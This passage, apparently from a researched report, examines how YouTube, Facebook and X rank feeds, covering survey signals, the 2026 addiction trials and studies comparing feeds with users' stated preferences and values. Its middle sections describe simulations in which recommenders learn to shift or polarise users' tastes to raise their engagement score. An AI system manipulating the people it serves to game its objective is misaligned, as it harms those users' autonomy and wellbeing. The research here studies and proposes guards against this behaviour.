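YouTube now says the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company considers how viewers feel as well as what they do. But Goodrow's post gives no weights, so an outsider can't tell how much a predicted five-star rating counts relative to an extra ten minutes of viewing.

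Some of YouTube's rules override satisfaction too. Goodrow notes that viewers may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. In 2019 the company began demoting such "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. As a result, people in the United States spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The change shows that an operator can substantially alter what its recommender promotes. Goodrow also argues that demoting these videos was good for business, because many advertisers avoid them.

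### Quality ratings and survey answers

Both companies were adding what Cunningham and colleagues call non-engagement signals, such as survey answers, user controls and quality ratings, which score a post regardless of who is viewing it, for instance for being informative or for being clickbait. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Much of it reports what participants said about their own companies' unpublished results, although it lists public evidence separately.

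The participants generally believed that many quality ratings increase retention beyond what ranking by predicted engagement achieves. An operator might miss this because the effect can take months or years to appear, as it did in two public examples. In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

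Timing matters because companies judge most changes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of target inside a company:

- company-wide figures, such as daily users and revenue
- team goals, which the company usually measures over 6 to 12 months against users who didn't get the new features
- launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks
- the ranking formula itself.

If engagement in the first two weeks looked like engagement after three or four weeks, a launch test would have counted against the quality terms in both examples. Leaders who cared only about long-term profit could therefore end up with a formula that reduced it, because their teams kept approving changes that looked good for two weeks. Longer tests would help, but there are too many possible combinations of weights to test each one for months. Past data can't identify the best weights either, because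 users who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways. The paper reports that there is no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention.

Operators disagree about how often quality and engagement conflict. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Many workshop participants had also found that lower-quality posts attracted more engagement, particularly on politics and health. Goodrow writes that YouTube has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than others. But a video's views depend partly on how often the recommender shows it, and YouTube was demoting flat-Earth videos. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on posts a ranked feed has already selected can't reveal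 the underlying relationship between quality and engagement.

An advantage of surveys is that platforms can ask a random sample of users about a random sample of posts, whereas a small minority of users supply most of the likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using survey answers in ranking. Predictions of users' answers were weak, though, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

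Survey answers also depend on the wording. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, so an operator can choose a question that produces the result it wants. According to the paper, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company can then present a demotion its staff already favoured as something users asked for.

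In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improved retention. Meta has since published some. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks randomly selected viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, and it trains a small model to predict their answers. When Meta's older rules had classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. Meta now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

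In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. Some improvement in ratings was expected, since engineers trained the model on the same survey question. The increase in engagement is more informative because it means Meta could serve users' stated interests on these videos without reducing their activity.

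In *Retentive Relevance*, another group of Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected nearly 64,000 answers in 18 countries and tested whether these helped predict who came back the next day. Adding the answer to a model that already used each person's past behaviour raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking instead whether the video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

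Meta then used predicted answers to the new question in ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03% and likes by 0.17%, while reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues say that a test this short can't establish any longer-term value to users.

Their result shows how a survey can bring a recommender closer to the operator's aim without bringing it closer to what users want. A person who wishes they could stop watching street fights may truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to come back for more. "Was this video worth your time?" is nearer to asking whether the viewer benefited, but in this study the answers didn't help predict whether the viewer returned. An operator that chose survey questions by how well they predicted retention would drop that question.

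### What the 2026 trials put on record

Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies, alleging that they deliberately addicted children. Executives have testified in these cases, and more internal documents have become public. One of the first verdicts came in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

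A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who took the two verdicts to mean the end of technology companies' "free rein to addict and harm children".

In Los Angeles, where Zuckerberg argued that unhappy users leave, lawyers also questioned him about Meta's strategy for attracting teenagers and "tweens". Evidence that a company wanted young users doesn't show that it meant to harm them or knew it was doing so. Some documents from an earlier lawsuit by Massachusetts bear more directly on what Meta knew. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal finding that only 0.72% of users switched on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Other documents from 2022 recorded that young users rarely changed their settings. Meta's staff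 therefore knew that an optional protection would reach very few people. But an internal study found that hiding likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by only 2% and had no effect on general well-being, so leaving this setting optional probably did little harm.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A jury can find it without deciding that anyone wanted the harm or knew that it was happening. The punitive award required more, because California law allows one only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice here includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the award doesn't require an intention to injure either. In ABC News's summary, the jury determined that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users "without concern for their well-being", which describes indifference to harm.

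We also learn little about ranking formulas from the verdict. American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. A jury could find autoplay negligent however well the recommender chose the videos.

Meta and YouTube deny designing their platforms to addict young people, and YouTube argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform. In June, the judge refused their requests for a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

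Most later cases have ended in settlements, which don't resolve the question of intent. In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, claiming that it had deliberately designed its apps to encourage compulsive use. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Meta calculated it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, while a lawyer for California put the figure closer to $193 billion. A company facing such sums has reason to settle even if it expects to win. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states and territories up to $18 billion and to change how its apps work for teenagers. It also settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, which was expected to continue against only Snap, the owner of Snapchat, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media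 Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026).

In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about Facebook's privacy promises. The judge called Meta's deception intentional and wrote that it was false to tell users they controlled their data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta says it will appeal. The ruling is a reason to be cautious about Meta's public statements, but it doesn't concern the News Feed's purpose.

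### Profit, error or tolerated harm

The simplest reading of this history is that the feeds made money, as their operators intended. The 2018 formula was a response to falling engagement, and it slowed the fall. Facebook corrected it within months in India, where it was losing users, and Zuckerberg would accept a safer version only if it did not reduce the metric. The later use of surveys and quality ratings also fits, since companies report that these bring people back. But this reading fits almost anything a company does, because most decent behaviour can be good for business in the long run. The best evidence against it would be a case in which managers knowingly accepted a lasting commercial loss for the sake of users. Facebook may have done so when it reduced the weights on civic and political posts, but it was under heavy public criticism at the time, and avoiding criticism also has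 commercial value.

The documents from 2017 and 2018 better support a different explanation, that the formula didn't measure what the managers wanted. Staff chose the weights in a hurry and used a comment's length to judge how meaningful it was. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but didn't understand how the change might backfire. The formula eventually fell short commercially too. In early 2019 Facebook's ranking team concluded that maximising "meaningful" interactions no longer increased visits. YouTube's early reliance on clicks is a clearer example of the same fault, since a platform gains little when viewers keep opening videos they don't want.

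By the end of 2018 Facebook's researchers had written that its incentives conflicted with its mission, and by April 2020 Zuckerberg had seen a proposed remedy. After that, keeping the term for most topics was a decision, and harder to excuse as an honest mistake. Stepanov's memo is the strongest evidence that managers foresaw harm and tolerated it, and the discussion of which weight for anger would be easier to defend also supports this. However, the memo is one employee's account of a meeting, and in that account Zuckerberg was open to a test. A manager who doubted the political parties' complaints could also reasonably have pointed out that the harm was less certain than the metric.

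These explanations fit different periods at Facebook. The formula's designers could have chosen it in good faith in 2017, and their superiors could have kept it in 2020 knowing its effects. None of the documents described here shows anyone at Facebook wanting users to quarrel. The public record on YouTube contains nothing like Stepanov's memo. The case that YouTube's managers knowingly tolerated harm rests mainly on the Los Angeles verdict, which the company is appealing.

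## How feeds change the users and creators they learn from

A recommender learns from what users do, but some of the posts it shows them also change what they like. Researchers call this a preference shift. Creators change too, because they can see which of their posts reach an audience. A feed's effects can therefore differ from its coded objective, even if the ranking formula contains nothing about changing people. Whether real recommenders learn to change people because doing so raises the score is more disputed.

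### Maximising today's engagement or the total

A short-sighted recommender chooses the post with the highest expected engagement now. If *s*ₜ is the user's state on day *t*, including their tastes, and *a*ₜ is the post it shows them, it chooses *a*ₜ to maximise:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *r* is the expected engagement. A far-sighted recommender chooses a whole series of posts to maximise the discounted sum over time:

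*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much engagement tomorrow counts relative to engagement today. What users see today affects their state tomorrow, so a post can score higher under the second formula because it changes the user in a way that raises later engagement.

In an invented example, neutral posts get 0.5 points of engagement a day. Provocative posts get only 0.4 on the first day, but seeing one shifts the user's taste, so provocative posts get 0.8 on each later day.

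| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Provocative posts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The short-sighted recommender compares 0.5 with 0.4 on the first day and picks the neutral post. Nothing has changed by the next morning, so it does the same. The far-sighted one compares the totals and picks provocative posts, and it would do so even with heavy discounting, as long as γ was above about 0.26. Neither formula has a term for provocation, and the engineers may never have thought about it.

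Short-sightedness offers only partial protection, because the recommender will keep a change going even though its formula gives no credit for starting one. If a friend sends the user one provocative post on day 1, the short-sighted recommender will compare 0.8 with 0.5 on day 2 and show provocative posts from then on.

### What recommenders have learned in simulations

Far-sighted recommenders are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. An engineer worried about shifting users' preferences might instead train the program to count only immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that this precaution can fail when a second process tunes the training process.

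Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users. For example, it can alter their interests or drive away the people whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the recommender wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

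One test for hidden incentives used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's reward by 0.5 points in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A program that considers only the current round should defect, and the ordinary short-sighted programs did.

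The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. A copy that had happened to cooperate earlier was now receiving the benefits, so it scored well and population-based training duplicated it.

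Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. They programmed its simulated users to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and to use the site less if the top article didn't interest them. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Users also changed without population-based training, because the researchers had built change into the environment. Population-based training increased that change, but only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

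To fix this, the researchers tried moving each program between copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple game but not on the news site.

An operator's routine testing resembles the outer process. Its teams try versions of a feed on separate groups of users and keep the version with the best results. A version that happened to make its users easier to please could be selected even though its ranking model predicted only the next reaction. Each version also keeps the same users throughout the test, which the researchers' remedy was meant to prevent. The selection may be much weaker on a real platform, however, because a company typically compares a few versions for a week or two, whereas the news simulation used 20 learners and replaced the worst of them every 10 steps.

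In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders that are far-sighted by design. They use "user tampering" to mean influencing users' opinions as a means to more engagement. To identify it without having to determine the software's intent, they compare the real system with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where posts never affect anyone's later preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system is engaging in user tampering.

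Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. Citing experiments on social media users, they programmed the simulated users to become keener on their own side after seeing material from the other side.

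The trained recommender first showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. Then, for roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed them right-wing articles they were unlikely to click on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which by then drew more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy with simulated users it had not been trained on.

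A much cruder rule, not designed to polarise anyone, earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. Tampering therefore increased the reward only slightly. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs still arrived at the polarising strategy. In a real feed, however, with thousands of topics and noisy clicks, a learning algorithm might never find so small an advantage. The researchers deliberately used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, unlike the methods that large platforms need. They acknowledge that their simulation reveals little about how tampering would appear in practice.

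### Deciding which changes to prevent

Before releasing a recommender, its operator would want to know whether it might shift people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what a platform showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each user's tastes and how they change, so engineers can use it to simulate how the same users' tastes would change with a new recommender.

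Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be too harmful, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. They then penalise recommenders that take people far from these shifts. One reference point is the user's initial tastes. Another is the tastes the user would have developed with a feed of random items, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts". The penalised recommender measures how well its items suit the user's current tastes, initial tastes and random-feed tastes, and maximises the sum of the three.

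The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check the estimates. The table gives the results when the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves:

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
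| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but from items that were worth nothing to its users when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting engagement as "slightly lower", but it was 30% below that of the unpenalised far-sighted recommender, a difference large enough for a company to notice.

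The method also worked, though less reliably, when the researchers had to estimate users' tastes from behaviour. It still ranked the penalised far-sighted recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An operator relying on that estimate would have thought the system much safer than it was.

Random feeds are a questionable standard of what is natural, as the three-day example shows. Three provocative posts are worth 1.2 points by the user's initial taste, and three neutral ones are worth 1.5. If the user's taste would have stayed the same without the recommender, the third quantity repeats these figures, and neutral posts have the higher total, 4.5 to 4.4. But a random feed contains provocative posts too. If they make up half of it, the user has a 50% chance of having acquired a taste for them by day 2 and a 75%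 chance by day 3. The provocative posts are worth 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.7 points by these "natural" tastes. They then have the higher total, 4.9 to 4.5, so the penalty fails to prevent the shift it was meant to prevent.

The method can also prevent changes that people would welcome. The figures for provocative posts could just as well describe someone who is bored by their first opera and loves the next two. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that analysing causes alone cannot separate the two cases. Separating them also requires knowing whether users want their preferences to change, and by what means. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them.

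Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask users before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender would have to predict the change reliably, which is also the hard part of Carroll and colleagues' method. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might get around this safeguard by changing what people want to want. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes block harmless changes, and they don't want a feed that freezes people's tastes.

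### Whether real feeds make people more predictable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known claim that this is already happening. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, he argued that recommenders trained to maximise clicks or engagement learn to manipulate users over time to make their choices more predictable. People with extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so one would expect the public to become more polarised, even though the algorithms are politically neutral.

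Russell based this on "theoretical analysis and simulations", citing work by Carroll and colleagues, including Russell himself. Their simulation can't show that extreme users are more predictable, because the researchers made users' choices less random in certain regions of taste to give the recommender a reason to push people there. They say that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentives, and that not all real settings are necessarily like this.

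Russell appealed to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictable behavior, but the evidence on what partisans read is more mixed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, note that highly partisan people seem more likely than moderates to engage with material from the other side. They quote a study in which people who looked at white supremacist websites were twice as likely to read the *New York Times* online that month as people who used Yahoo! News. Such readers may still be predictable if they reliably click on whatever makes them furious, but researchers would need to measure this.

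A more basic objection is that a system must be rewarded for later engagement before it can learn to give up clicks now for clicks next month. X's formula, for instance, adds up the predicted reactions to a single post. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar doubt in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*. The contributor accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences but questioned whether existing ones do, because any gain from making people more predictable would be small compared with the noise in the data and the gain from finding posts they already like. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send.

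Since then the objection has lost some of its force, because several platforms have built systems that look further ahead:

- *Within a session.* *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a recommender that looked only one step ahead, on 40 million users of a video platform. Watches of at least 10 seconds rose by 15.81%.
- *Between users and creators.* *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that optimises the long-run value of each user's relationship with each creator. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, an app where viewers buy gifts for hosts, it raised revenue by 38.64%. On the short-video feed of Kuaishou, a large Chinese platform, it raised weekly retention by 0.021%.
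- *Across a whole list.* Kuaishou also tested a system that generates about 70 possible lists of videos and picks one, using a model trained on what happens over a session. According to *SWIM* (2026), time in the app rose by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%.
- *On later visits.* Pinterest, where people save pictures and links called Pins, has trained a recommender to predict whether users will return to what they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million people in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%, as *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports. The company has also trained its home feed on the engagement that follows later from an action, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*.

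Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the leaders in applying reinforcement learning to recommendation and say this work has produced significant gains in real use.

These systems have some incentive to change their users, but they often optimise over short periods. RecoMind looks ahead only to the end of the session, which leaves little time to change a user's political views. The tests also measured behaviour rather than tastes, so people may have come back because the recommendations had improved or because their tastes had changed. Kuaishou's researchers regard even a 0.02% gain in retention as highly significant, since it means millions of additional active users. A company that values such gains has reason to keep whatever produces them, even if it is a shift in preferences that these measurements can't detect.

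*User Manipulation in Recommender Systems* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Carroll, treats it as an open question whether real systems act on these incentives. To answer it, researchers would have to trace a full loop in which what users engage with affects what the platform shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. Stray and colleagues found evidence for each link in at least one study. For example, automated accounts that watch partisan videos get more of them, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how people vote. But the effects tend to be small or to depend on the context, and the studies measure different things. Stray and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the whole loop for a recommender outside a simulation, although there is now field evidence that exposure to X's feed has lasting effects.

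They propose experiments that would use the same measures throughout. For example, researchers could have a browser extension engage with extreme videos in the background and track how a person's recommendations change. Separately, they could add such videos to people's feeds and survey their attitudes. Averages might still hide large effects on a few people, or small ones that build up over years.

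Russell's claim about the incentive is therefore well supported, because the far-sighted formula rewards changing people whenever doing so raises the system's score. But the evidence does not establish that deployed systems have learned to act on that incentive. Russell blamed the lack of large-scale experiments on the companies' secrecy. If he is right, the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against the effect.

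### Creators who make what the feed rewards

A short-sighted recommender can also transform a feed without changing any user's tastes, because creators respond to it. Suppose a cookery channel finds that its complaints about restaurant prices get twice as many views as its recipes. It films more complaints, and other channels copy it. Even if the ranking model predicts perfectly, viewers who would still rather watch a recipe then see more complaints, because there are fewer new recipes to recommend.

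Politicians seem to respond in the same way. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites evidence that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The European parties that complained to Facebook about its 2018 formula described a similar change in their own posts. Stray and colleagues point out that newspapers and cable channels also adapt to their audiences, though more slowly.

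This adaptation makes a feed's effects harder to test. When a platform tries a new formula on 5% of its users, creators keep making posts for the formula used on the other 95%, so the test shows how the new formula ranks posts made for the old one. If the platform then adopts the new formula for everyone, creators have a reason to change what they make, and the results may differ from the trial. For example, a formula that rewards long comments might look harmless in a trial, but creators might later learn to write posts that provoke long comments.

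### Users who steer their feeds

Users also learn how feeds respond to them. A person who loves an obscure kind of music might like and replay clips of it more often than they want to, so that the recommender will supply more. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) cites interviews and a large experiment in which people used their ideas about how the algorithm works to tailor their own feeds. In the paper's own online survey of 100 users, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds.

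Activists have organised campaigns of this kind to promote authors they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when these campaigns can work. The recommender in their model has data on only some of its users' reactions and predicts the rest from the strongest patterns in that data. A minority with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, so the recommender discards it and offers these users the same popular items as everyone else.

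If enough people from the majority pretend to like one of the minority's items, the pattern of the minority's preferences becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. Too little pretence has no effect, but too much causes the recommender to treat the people pretending as members of the minority and recommend things they don't like. Under the right conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. A platform that values engagement also benefits, because the people pretending engage more than they otherwise would.

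The researchers also simulated a campaign using real records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They altered the records of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular titles, making each appear to have taken up a niche book. A recommender trained on these records served readers with niche tastes much better and lost very little accuracy overall. The result is evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that a typical campaign would succeed, because few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

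Strategic behaviour also makes engagement harder to interpret. A man who finishes gardening videos to keep politics out of his feed leaves the same record as a keen gardener. If he began doing this last month, his tastes would appear from the recommender's data to have changed. Ashton and Franklin note that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has discovered what they like, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

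## Whether feeds show people what they say they want

When clicks don't show what users want, researchers can ask them. Two studies of X (still called Twitter during the first) compared the feed's learned behaviour with users' stated preferences. In one, researchers asked people about individual posts, and in the other, about their values in life.

### Asking about each post

In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. Many took part more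 than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The chronological feed serves as a baseline because it reflects people's own choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows only furious columnists will see angry tweets in any order. The algorithm added to whatever anger was already there:

| Share of political tweets that... | Chronological feed | Algorithm's feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
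| were hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The paper gives its main results in standard deviations, a measure of how much users' chronological feeds differed from one another. Readers saw more anger in the tweets the algorithm selected, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 for political tweets alone. Across all tweets, partisanship and hostility to opponents were each higher by 0.24. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17), angrier (by 0.27) and slightly happier (by 0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel less angry, reasoning that a company tests its algorithm for retention and contented users come back. Because readers may misjudge a stranger's mood, the researchers also had the language model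 GPT-4 label the tweets, and found the same pattern.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the algorithm's tweets averaged 0.53 and the chronological ones 0.51, a slight preference for the algorithm. For political tweets, the algorithm averaged 0.47 and the chronological feed 0.52. That gap is statistically significant but small, equivalent to five in every hundred answers changing from "yes" to "indifferent". In both feeds, people wanted more of the political tweets than they rejected, but a list of the newest tweets did better on politics than a system trained on a large record of behaviour. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the same system made people spend more time on the platform.

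The chronological feed used as a baseline favours whoever posts most. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the algorithm's. Some of the difference in anger may therefore come from the calm prose of news agencies, and a different baseline could have produced a smaller gap. The sample was also politically lopsided, as 77% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

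### Letting the answers set the order

The researchers next ranked the 20 or so tweets that each person had rated, according to how much the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

Nearly all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, but attacks on their opponents were about as common as before.

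Whether such a feed is better depends on what people use it for. Entertainment was the main reason for using Twitter for 49% of participants, staying informed for 36%, and seeing different points of view for only 2%. An agreeable feed may suit most of these users but leave them with a poorer idea of what their opponents think.

A small change to the method avoided much of the problem. Users could give only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile of two tied tweets first, hostility fell sharply and the share of like-minded tweets didn't rise. The feed still matched users' stated preferences equally well, because the change reordered only tweets that the user had rated equally.

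The exercise makes ranking by stated preferences look better than it would in practice because it used people's real answers. An operator would have to predict those answers, and the platforms' predictions are weak. The exercise may also understate what such ranking could do. Engagement ranking had already picked about half of the 20 tweets, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side to choose from. No one tested whether people would keep returning to the re-ranked feed.

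### Answers that are too respectable

A common objection to surveys is that people give answers that make them look good. If participants were embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, they would have rated the algorithm's political tweets poorly even if they liked them. The gap on political tweets is small enough that this could explain it. However, people trying to look good would presumably also have said they wanted tweets from the other side, and these participants mostly said they did not.

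In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to arrange a news feed for an invented person, which they hoped would reduce embarrassment. Participants favoured accurate and varied sources, but balanced these against what would entertain that person. They rated the resulting feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The study can't show how common the mismatch is, because the researchers excluded volunteers whose behaviour already matched their stated wishes.

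An idealised answer may also be a useful one. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict which news articles people "actually" wanted to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. The first was more inclined to recommend a paternity scandal, and the second personal finance tips. They then gave new participants a recommendation from one model or the other. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed:

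| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.3 | 3.5 |

All participants read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the ratings don't come only from those who wanted to read it. The pattern fits the model in which people click on impulse but judge on reflection. But the benefits are also self-reported, and someone who thinks people ought to read about pensions may feel obliged to report having gained from it. Khambatta and colleagues asked participants whether they would come back but didn't observe whether they did.

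### Comparing a feed with people's values

Asking people about every post tires them, and their answers cover only the posts in the survey. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked people what they care about in general (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include tradition, caring, achievement and hedonism. A browser extension collected each participant's algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow.

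The researchers treated posts from followed accounts as the pool the algorithm could choose from, so their analysis leaves out the posts it adds from strangers. They estimated how much more or less likely a post was to be promoted into "For You" if it expressed a given value. Posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society were the most likely to be promoted. The algorithm demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for all people.

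Epstein and colleagues then compared the order in which each person ranked the 19 values with the order in which the algorithm promoted them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a user ranks five values in the order caring, tolerance, achievement, security, tradition, and the algorithm promotes them in the order achievement, tradition, tolerance, caring, security. The correlation is −0.2, so the two orders look mostly unrelated, with a slight lean towards reversal.

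Across participants, the average correlation was −0.15. The accounts people followed matched their values much better, with a correlation of 0.30, and equally well for both parties. So people had chosen sources that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those sources that matched those values less well.

The result differed by party, averaging −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. For Republicans, the order of promotion was nearly unrelated to their values. Participants sensed the difference between the parties, but both groups overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

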